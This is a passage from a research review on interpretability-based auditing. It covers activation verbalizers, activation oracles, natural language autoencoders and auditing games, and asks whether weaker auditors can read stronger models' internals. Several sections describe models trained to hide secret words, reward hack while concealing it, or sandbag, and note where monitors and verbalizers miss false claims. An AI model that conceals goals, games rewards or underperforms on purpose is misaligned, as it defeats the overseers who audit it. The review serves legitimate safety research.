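An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer any question about a set of activations. One of their tests used models that give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. The method has four steps:

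1. The auditor runs the subject model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer, about halfway through the network. This gives one list of numbers for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.
2. The auditor writes a question for the verbalizer, with a placeholder for each recorded list.
3. When the verbalizer reaches a placeholder, a program adds the recorded list v to the verbalizer's own activations h at an early layer. It first rescales v to the same length as h, so the new activations are h + |h| · v/|v|.
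4. The verbalizer processes the rest of the question as usual and writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each verbalizer on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions hidden from the verbalizer, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the verbalizer had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. This prediction task needs no human labelling because any text supplies the answer. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

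The verbalizer named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It often gives a wrong answer with no indication of uncertainty, so an auditor needs some way to test its answers.

Each verbalizer started as a copy of the subject model and read only that model or fine-tuned versions of it. The third step depends on this because two networks trained separately can store the same information in completely different places, so adding one network's activations to the other's would usually produce nonsense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers typically build explainers from a copy of the subject model, and that this usually works better than starting from another model.

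Anthropic's verbalizers are also made from the models they explain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that pairs a verbalizer with a second model, which tries to rebuild the original activations from the verbalizer's description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both parts are modified copies of the subject model, and that the subject models included Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is much more capable than the open models used in most of this research, but its verbalizer was made from the same model, so there was no capability gap.

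This is awkward for an auditor who doesn't trust the subject model, because a copy may have inherited whatever flaw the auditor is looking for. An explainer built from an older, trusted model would need the activations translated.

### An 8B model against a 70B model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested how much starting from a copy helps. Their main subject model was Llama-3.1-8B, and they trained five models to explain it:

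- Llama-3.1-8B itself
- Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, which has the same architecture and very similar training
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions
- Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from a different developer
- Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger and more capable model from the same family.

The explainers learned from features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the subject model and that already had descriptions. An explainer receives a feature as a list of numbers in place of a word and has to describe the kind of text that activates the feature.

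Llama-3.1-70B's activations are lists of numbers twice as long as the subject model's, so it can't take in the subject model's activations directly. Li and colleagues added a linear projection, which converts each list to the right length by taking weighted sums of its numbers. In one version the projection started from random values, and in the other they first fitted it to bring the subject model's activations on ordinary web text as close as possible to the 70B model's activations on the same text. Qwen3-8B's projection also started from random values.

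They tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training. They also tested them on complete activations and on differences between pairs of activations, two kinds of input absent from training. A pair might come from the same sentence written about Paris and about Rome, so the difference isolates the effect of changing the city. In the table, the first column of scores shows how closely the new descriptions match the existing ones, as judged by another language model. The other columns show simulation scores multiplied by 100.

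| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features (match) | Features (simulation) | Complete activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
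| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training, best of five tries | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources but can change the weights only in a limited number of directions. Li and colleagues used it for the 70B model, so the fairest comparison is with the 8B model trained the same way.

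The 70B model never clearly beat the 8B model at explaining the 8B model. With the pre-trained projection, it came close on features, where its simulation score was not significantly different from the best. On complete activations, it scored 33.8, far below the 8B model's 50.6. Even the untrained 8B model, at 43.3, and the simple method of copying the description of the most similar training feature did better than the 70B model.

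### How much of the gap is translation

The two versions of the 70B model have the same capability and differ only in whether the projection started out pre-trained or random. On matching the existing descriptions, the pre-trained projection closed about 84% of the gap between the 70B model with a random projection and the 8B model. It closed about 56% of the gap on complete activations and 39% on activation differences. Translation therefore explains most of the shortfall on features and a good part of it in the other two cases.

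The projection could explain more of the gap than that. LoRA also limited how much training could change the projection, so one that started random probably stayed largely random, and its score of 63.9 is weak evidence of what a 70B model could do. The pre-trained projection was imperfect too. Li and colleagues measured how closely each explainer's activations followed the subject model's on the same features, and the 70B model reached only 54% with that projection, compared with 94% for Llama-3-8B and 89% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A nonlinear projection might have closed more of the gap.

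Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between the explainer's and the subject model's activations predicts how well the explainer does. This fits most of their results, including that Llama-3-8B, a different model, matched Llama-3.1-8B almost exactly. "Self-knowledge" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the advantage, since a closely related model has it too.

But Qwen3-8B, which had almost no similarity by the same measure, still scored 70.3 on features after training. Li and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the subject. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 on its own features, while its instruction-following version scored 57.1. That version's activations had probably drifted a little from the original's, but its greater skill at the task mattered more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above the 32 to 33 from copying the description of a similar feature.

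An outside explainer also learned more slowly. With 1,024 training features per layer, less than 1% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B, the outside explainer, reached only 24% to 66%. Slower learning matters to an auditor because someone has to produce a trustworthy description for every training example.

The table is only indirect evidence about weak auditors, because none of the explainers of Llama-3.1-8B was much less capable than Llama-3.1-8B itself, and descriptions like "names of cities" take little capability to write. It does show that a more capable model can read activations badly if the translation is poor, which counts against the idea that capability is all that matters. A less capable explainer would have the same translation problem and might have others.

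### Predicting what an intervention will do

Li and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B about cause and effect, with each model explaining itself and the other. One task used activation patching. A model processes "Paris is the capital of", but the experimenters replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the model's answer changes and what the new answer is. In the other task, the subject model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer has to predict its answer without the hint. The scores are the percentage of predictions that were exactly right:

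| Subject model | Explainer | Activation patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | itself | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | itself | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Qwen3-8B was the better explainer overall, but it still did worse than Llama-3.1-8B at explaining Llama-3.1-8B.

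Very little of this advantage seems to come from reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the patching task without showing it the replacement activations, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, which is still higher than Llama-3.1-8B's score with the activations. The hint task involves no recorded activations. The advantage more likely arises because a copy of the subject model tends to give the same answers, so it can predict the subject model's answer by working out its own.

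An auditor with white-box access can delete the hint and run the model again, so they don't need that kind of self-knowledge. An explainer would save time only when there are many such questions.

### A 4B model reads a 34B model

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closest to testing a weak reader on a strong model. It uses one explainer for several subject models. Each subject model gets an adapter, a small network that replaces Li and colleagues' linear projection and turns an activation into a series of artificial tokens for the explainer to read. The adapter first learns to help the unchanged explainer reconstruct the text that produced the activation. Then the adapter and the explainer train together on questions such as what profession a person in the text had.

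The explainer receives only what the adapter extracts from the activation, not the text itself. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and BERTScore measures how similar their meanings are. Higher scores are better on both.

| Subject model | Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
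| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | itself | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | 0.299 | 0.377 |

The 4B explainer read Llama-3.1-8B's activations almost as well as Llama did. The explainer scored best on the largest subject model, Yi-1.5-34B, so its readings didn't get steadily worse as subject models grew. The subject models that also read their own activations generally did better than the explainer, but mostly by a small margin.

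Outside explainers lost much less here than in Li and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that the adapter can learn far more complicated translations than a linear projection, and it trained on hundreds of thousands of examples before the questions began. The tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that much of a model's advantage at reading its own activations disappears once another model has a good adapter.

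With Llama-3.1-8B as the subject, larger explainers still generally scored higher, and the 14B explainer did slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B did when explaining its own activations. But training mattered more than size. Methods that insert activations into an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B had ROUGE-L scores of about 0.07, while the trained 0.6B explainer scored 0.239.

An auditor could also keep most of the explainer fixed. After training Qwen3-4B to read one subject model, the researchers froze it and trained only a new adapter for the next subject. When the new subject was Llama-3.1-8B, BERTScore fell from 0.369 to 0.346. Developers could therefore study one small explainer for a long time and reuse it on each new model, but they would still have to train and trust a new adapter each time.

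The main weakness of this evidence is that a 4B model could have answered most of the questions by reading the text. The texts had at most 64 tokens, and the questions asked for their topic, their gist or a fact they mentioned. The experiment shows that a small model can recover what a larger one has just read, but not that the small model can follow reasoning it couldn't do itself. A large model's activations for "the patient is a retired teacher" may have to contain the word "teacher" in some form, however sophisticated its reasoning about the patient is.

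Some of the scores don't depend on activations. When the researchers removed the adapter's output, the trained explainer still did fairly well at classification, presumably because it had learned what answers to expect, but it did much worse on facts and gist.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the answer was in the subject model's weights but not in the text. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, gave them only a name, and asked a verbalizer for details such as the person's favourite food. The verbalizers answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They were copies of the models before fine-tuning, so they were about as capable as their subjects but didn't know the biographies. Reading activations partly made up for that missing knowledge, but the experiment didn't test a difference in general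 capability.

### Explanations from outside the family

Models can also explain their decisions in ordinary text, without special access to activations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help others predict what a model will do. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, first without the explanation and then with it.

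The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, for instance, the explanation has delivered 7 of the 20 points available, or 35%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model:

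| Model family | Own explanation | Outside explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was slightly more useful than an outside one, which delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The outside explainers saw only the question and the answer, so the results don't show how they would have done with access to activations. Some of the advantage may come from the model's written reasoning, which the outside explainers couldn't see. The Gemma models write no such reasoning and had the smallest advantage.

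Other tests give conflicting results on whether models have any privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. But in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), an outside explainer scored 78.5% on one model's behaviour, and the model itself scored higher.

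Some of a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did about as well, so the models might not have used any information about their activations. Experiments comparing explainers need the same input-only control, because a less capable explainer could appear to read activations when it is only guessing from the question.

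Having the subject model's weights may matter more than having a record of the particular run. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a hidden instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original run, while others read the same model's activations as it processed an altered version of the conversation, such as one with a new instruction at the start. The original activations improved the score by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all the monitors were built on the subject model, so an auditor using a different model might lose more.

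Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and it is moderately good news for outside auditors. If privileged access gave a large advantage on every task, an auditor who refused to rely on a copy of the subject model would always be at a serious disadvantage.

### Thirteen times smaller

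*Universal Activation Verbalizer* appears to have tested the widest size gaps with a smaller explainer. Qwen3-4B read Yi-1.5-34B, which is more than eight times its size, and the 0.6B model read Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 13 times its size. But Qwen3-4B may not have been the less capable model in its pair, because it dates from 2025 and Yi-1.5-34B from 2024, and small models improved quickly in that time. The 0.6B explainer was more clearly the weaker model in its pair, and it had the lowest scores.

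Two results at different sizes also aren't enough to tell whether the capability an auditor needs levels off or keeps rising as subject models become more capable. Qwen3-4B read four subject models, but they came from three developers, and differences between the model families could hide the effect of capability.

These experiments haven't yet tested the case that matters most for auditing, in which the subject model computes something its explainer couldn't. Researchers could start with arithmetic. Suppose a large model can work out 347 × 26 + 518 without writing any steps, and a small model can't. Researchers could record the large model's activations partway through, give them to the small model, and ask it for 347 × 26, which is 9,022. They would first have to confirm that the large model computes this product, since it might use another method. To detect guessing, they would also have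 to give some explainers activations from a different calculation. If small explainers did as well as large ones, they would be reading a result they couldn't have produced. This would still be a lenient test, because the small model already has the concept of a product and the researchers already know what to ask.

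## How can an auditor tell whether an explanation of internals is true?

The arithmetic test works because anyone can work out the right answer, but nobody has the right answer in a real audit. An auditor who reads "the model suspects that this is a test" has to predict what else would happen if that description were true, then check whether it does. If such checks take little effort and false explanations fail them, a weak auditor can use explanations from any source, even an untrustworthy one.

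Researchers can check an explanation by using it to predict when part of the network will activate on new text. They can also change an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies, or try to rebuild an activation from its explanation alone.

### A neuron for days of the week

OpenAI's simulation scores for descriptions of GPT-2's neurons come from a prediction test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) applied a stricter test to 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. It took each description to mean that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing examples that fit the description, to check whether the neuron activated on them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron,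 to check whether those passages fit the description.

GPT-4 described one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron activated on sentences about Wednesday and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday. These descriptions were supposed to be GPT-4's best, but on average, neurons activated on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions fitted only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. The descriptions did capture something real, since they did far worse when paired with random neurons.

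A description can have such errors and still score well because OpenAI computed the score on only ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Prediction tests like this are easy to run, but they catch only the mistakes that the chosen text reveals. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 mentions 2001, the five random passages have about a 0.05% chance of exposing the error. A tester who writes a sentence about 2001 finds it at once.

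They also can't show whether the model uses the information. Huang and colleagues tested this by changing neurons' values. In their example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace a neuron's value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the answer, the model should now say 2001. The researchers ran similar tests on neurons that supposedly represented numbers, verbs, times or places, and found little or no effect, even when they changed groups of neurons with similar descriptions. Part of the problem may be the choice to explain individual neurons, since networks probably spread important information across many of them.

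The same caution applies to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from activations. Barez and colleagues note that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, which establishes correlation but not causation.

Researchers have since devised more varied tests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, for instance, introduced five new ways to score descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

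### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

Interventions can give much better results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses an earlier experiment as its standard, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A tracing tool suggested that the model first represents Texas and then arrives at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the prediction was specific. Random interference might have stopped the model from answering Austin, but it probably would not have made the model answer Sacramento.

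But the test required the researchers to train a more readable substitute for the model and then put a great deal of work into each prompt. An auditor can't do that for everything a model computes, so auditors have a strong incentive to find a test that runs automatically.

### From an activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders have such a test built into their training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one as follows:

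1. They make two modified copies of the subject model. The verbalizer takes in an activation h where it would normally take in a word, and writes a description. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the description and outputs an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many passages. The verbalizer practises producing the summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor practises the reverse. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
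3. The two copies then train together on new activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that give a small squared distance between h and ĥ, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the same distance.
4. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier writing style, so that its descriptions don't turn into a code that only the reconstructor can read.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

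1 − (mean of |h − ĥ|²) / (mean of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The practice in step 2 gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gives 0.6 to 0.8.

The method scores every description without anyone having to label data, but it takes a lot of computing because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical to run the method on every token of a long transcript.

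The larger problem is that a description can score well without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. They put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

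The researchers also confirm important findings in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 began a couplet with a line ending in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

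In another test, the model was told that even numbers earn a reward, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, could produce the same result. An intervention can therefore show that a state affects behaviour without showing what kind of state it is.

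This ambiguity matters most for hidden beliefs and goals. References to the model being tested appeared more often in descriptions of its internals during evaluations than during ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the evaluations more realistic. An internal state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, and there is no independent record of what the model believed.

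### Trademark and copyright

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it correctly. A description identifies an activation if it contains enough information to pick it out from others. An auditor also has to be able to tell whether the description is true.

Denamganaï tested this on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the reconstructor as a stand-in for the auditor. The reconstructor turned each of two competing descriptions into an activation, and the description whose activation was closer to the real one won. This test favours the autoencoder, since a human auditor can't compare a description with the activation directly.

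The first test compared the correct description with descriptions of other conversations, eight for each of 40 conversations, and the correct one won all 320 comparisons. The second test compared it with versions of itself that contained one false claim, such as one that only changed "trademark" to "copyright". The correct description won only 60.2% of these comparisons, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing.

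Adding one false claim to a description increased the reconstruction's error, measured as the angle between activations, by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of another conversation. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor therefore penalised rewording a true description much more than adding a false claim that left the wording almost unchanged.

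The result covers one autoencoder and 35 conversations. The test treated the original descriptions as true, although verbalizers often get details wrong. Such errors probably don't explain the result. If a quarter of the changed claims had been false to begin with, and those comparisons had split evenly, the originals would still have won only about 64% of the remaining comparisons. All the claims were about the conversation, so an auditor could have checked them by reading it. Claims about what a model intends, for which an auditor most needs the tool, remain untested.

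Denamganaï cites an earlier example of the same problem. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) trained a similar system on Qwen3-8B and used its descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates, succeeding 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes classified the same kind of activations better than GPT-5 could by reading the descriptions. For a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles, which is specific enough to identify the activation even though the name and the objects are wrong.

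The descriptions failed more badly on arithmetic. When the subject model read a problem such as "4 * 7 =", they mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. On problems of medium difficulty, a probe recovered the first digit of the answer with 100% accuracy, so the activation contained information that the descriptions left out. Chalnev also warns of the reverse error, in which a verbalizer that can guess the original text may solve the problem itself and output a result that the activation never contained.

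In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an autoencoder on implausible descriptions. According to Denamganaï, its final reconstruction score was 0.68, close to the standard version's 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* mentions another experiment, in which a model that saw the text but not the activation wrote descriptions that allowed about equally good reconstruction.

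### When better reconstruction makes worse descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how useful the descriptions are for tasks that resemble auditing. They found that the descriptions can reveal things the subject model knows but doesn't report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's native language, age group or historical period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. (Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger auditor would have less to gain from the descriptions.)

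All the measures improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, descriptions became less likely to reveal a text's historical period or a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. An auditor who chose an autoencoder by its reconstruction score could therefore pick a less useful one.

Bazzani and Mossing made their descriptions more accurate by rewarding claims that a language model could verify against the text and penalizing false ones. This worked when they did it briefly at the end of training, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. They couldn't apply the same reward to claims about the model's reasoning, because nobody has correct answers to check them against.

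Vague descriptions are a problem for auditors because no test can refute them. Activation Oracles are verbalizers that take questions, and *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that 49.4% of their answers were generic. When researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles often gave confident but made-up answers. Some apparent successes came from what *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion, in which the oracle infers the nearby text and paraphrases it. A control that is given only the input text would expose this. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data reduced both vagueness and fabrication, but only modestly.

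### Oracles that can't find their own word

Training a reader on the model under inspection can make it worse at reading that model, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words, such as "moon" or "leaf". They trained a separate reader, or oracle, on the activations of each copy, plus one on the activations of the original Qwen3-8B, and asked the oracles for the hidden words.

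These are the results for subject models that would give hints and had trained only on the word game:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no hidden word | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "moon" model was especially bad at finding "moon". Probes could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the information reached it but didn't appear in its answers. A plausible reason is that the word left a trace in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one right answer from another, and training may have taught the oracle to ignore it.

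The differences were smaller for subject models that refused to discuss the word, though training on the same word still gave no reliable advantage. An auditor could easily miss this kind of blind spot, because the oracle still found many other words and would look fairly reliable on a general accuracy test. In a real audit, nobody would know which word to test.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

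The auditor could also train the subject model to explain itself. This training normally uses examples of how the model behaved before the training began. But training changes the model's behaviour, so the model might learn to describe how it used to behave.

*Introspective Coupling* tested this with Qwen3-8B. In one task, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the model had to predict how it would answer with a hint removed. The researchers trained it on predictions that were correct for the original model, and used a penalty to keep its other behaviour close to the original's, but some behaviour changed anyway. Suppose the original model picked A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model picks B both times. If the trained model had only memorised the predictions it was trained on, it would still predict that removing the hint changes its answer.

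Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in online stories and 63% for predicting refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more, and the explanations matched the original model better than the trained one.

The researchers also swapped activations between pairs of prompts. Swaps that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests the model computes its answer and its explanation partly in the same place, which is better evidence that the explanation is true than a matching answer alone.

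An auditor can check whether a hint changed the model's answer by rerunning the model without the hint, and so doesn't need the model's explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would be equally accurate about a goal that no simple change to the prompt reveals, or whether a model disposed to hide such a goal would report it.

### The subject's own weights or someone else's

Copies and close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B read its activations best, but a copy starts with the same knowledge and assumptions as the model it reads. Denamganaï cites work by Millicent Li and others showing that verbalizers, the models that put activations into words, often report their own knowledge instead of the subject model's. When the verbalizer is a copy of the subject, the auditor can't easily tell which model's knowledge it is reporting.

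A copy may also share the subject's faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a verbalizer from a model with a planted hidden motive, and the verbalizer sometimes named the motive even though its own training data never mentioned it. The shared weights helped in that case, but if a model had learned to conceal its motive more thoroughly, a verbalizer built from it might conceal the motive too, and the reconstruction score would not reveal this.

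One compromise is to build the reader from an earlier version of the subject, before the training that might have introduced the flaw. The oracle that did best at finding hidden words was trained on the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Autoencoders made for the original models also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest. The researchers then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and had the verbalizer describe the difference. These descriptions revealed the secret word in most of the models that had one.

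The method needs a trusted earlier version that is still similar enough to the new one. It can't help with a flaw that both versions share, and heavy retraining could make the old reader unreliable. For a completely new model, an auditor could use an independent reader with an adapter, accept somewhat worse readings, and compare them with those from a copy. If both give the same unexpected answer, that is better evidence than either alone, provided the answer couldn't be inferred from the text.

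### Who has to believe the auditor?

Even a correct reading of a model's internals may not persuade others. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Redwood imagines a reporter trained to answer honestly about what a model knows. The reporter's answers indicate that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that this would prompt a strong response, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method.

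Redwood still sees uses for such methods. They could lead auditors to an input that makes the model misbehave, and anyone could then observe the misbehaviour. They could also help people interpret suspicious behaviour, or persuade a developer's own staff to take more precautions. Evidence from internals might be enough if it also predicted the model's behaviour well.

One reader replied that interpretability researchers should treat the argument as a challenge to explain better to decision-makers why a suspicious reading from a deception probe is alarming. Better explanations would help if the obstacle were unfamiliarity, but not where the sceptics are right that the reading might be false.

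*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the opposite concern, that outsiders may believe explanations too easily. Anthropic told the public that its method turns Claude's thoughts into text. A regulator who took that literally might treat a description as the model's own account of its thinking, or treat the absence of incriminating descriptions as proof of innocence.

Both concerns matter when several parties have to accept one auditor's report, for example under an agreement between rival states or developers. If the auditor finds an input that triggers bad behaviour, each party with access to the model can run it. Parties with white-box access can also repeat an intervention, like the one that changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, and everyone can see the resulting behaviour. A verbalizer's description is harder to defend, because the accused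 party can point to the false claims that verbalizers make. A cryptographic proof could show only that the auditor ran the verbalizer correctly, not that its description is true.

Redwood suggests that advance commitments might get around some of this resistance. The parties could agree on a reading that would trigger a response, and measure how often the method gives false alarms on models with and without known flaws. They would have to do both before anyone knew whose model would fail.

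## Do auditors find more when they can see inside the model?

Even an unconvincing reading of a model's internals can give an auditor something to investigate. In auditing games, researchers measure how much such leads help by comparing auditors who have access to the internals with auditors who don't. If access makes up for missing capability, a weak auditor with access should do about as well as a strong one without it.

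### The one team that failed

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported the best-known of these games in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to reward hack, meaning to pursue whatever scores well in training instead of what the developers wanted, and to conceal this. Anthropic, which has since reused the game, describes the model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The auditors had to find the single hidden motive that explains all the habits.

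Three of the four teams uncovered the model's objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only send queries did not. Four teams are too few to show much. If the extra access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would be a one in four chance that it was the query-only team.

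The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, because the team that failed had neither. The data may have mattered more, because the game planted the behaviour by training the model on documents that describe it, a method Sheshadri and colleagues adopted. A team that can search such documents may find the answer written out, without looking at any activations.

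*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools on the game. The agent solved it in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%, about what four independent attempts would achieve if someone always recognised the right answer among them.

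Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents with a verbalizer outperformed agents without one, and could succeed even without the training data. Here too, though, a copy of the subject model read the internals.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a less encouraging result. Black-box access wasn't enough for the auditors to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Several white-box methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. As they point out, this is weak evidence that the auditors would have won with these methods. The game had one team of auditors and ten models, and the same team can't play again once it knows the answers.

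### An instruction that the auditor can't decode

One experiment set out to test a weaker auditor on a stronger model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. There were three kinds of secret:

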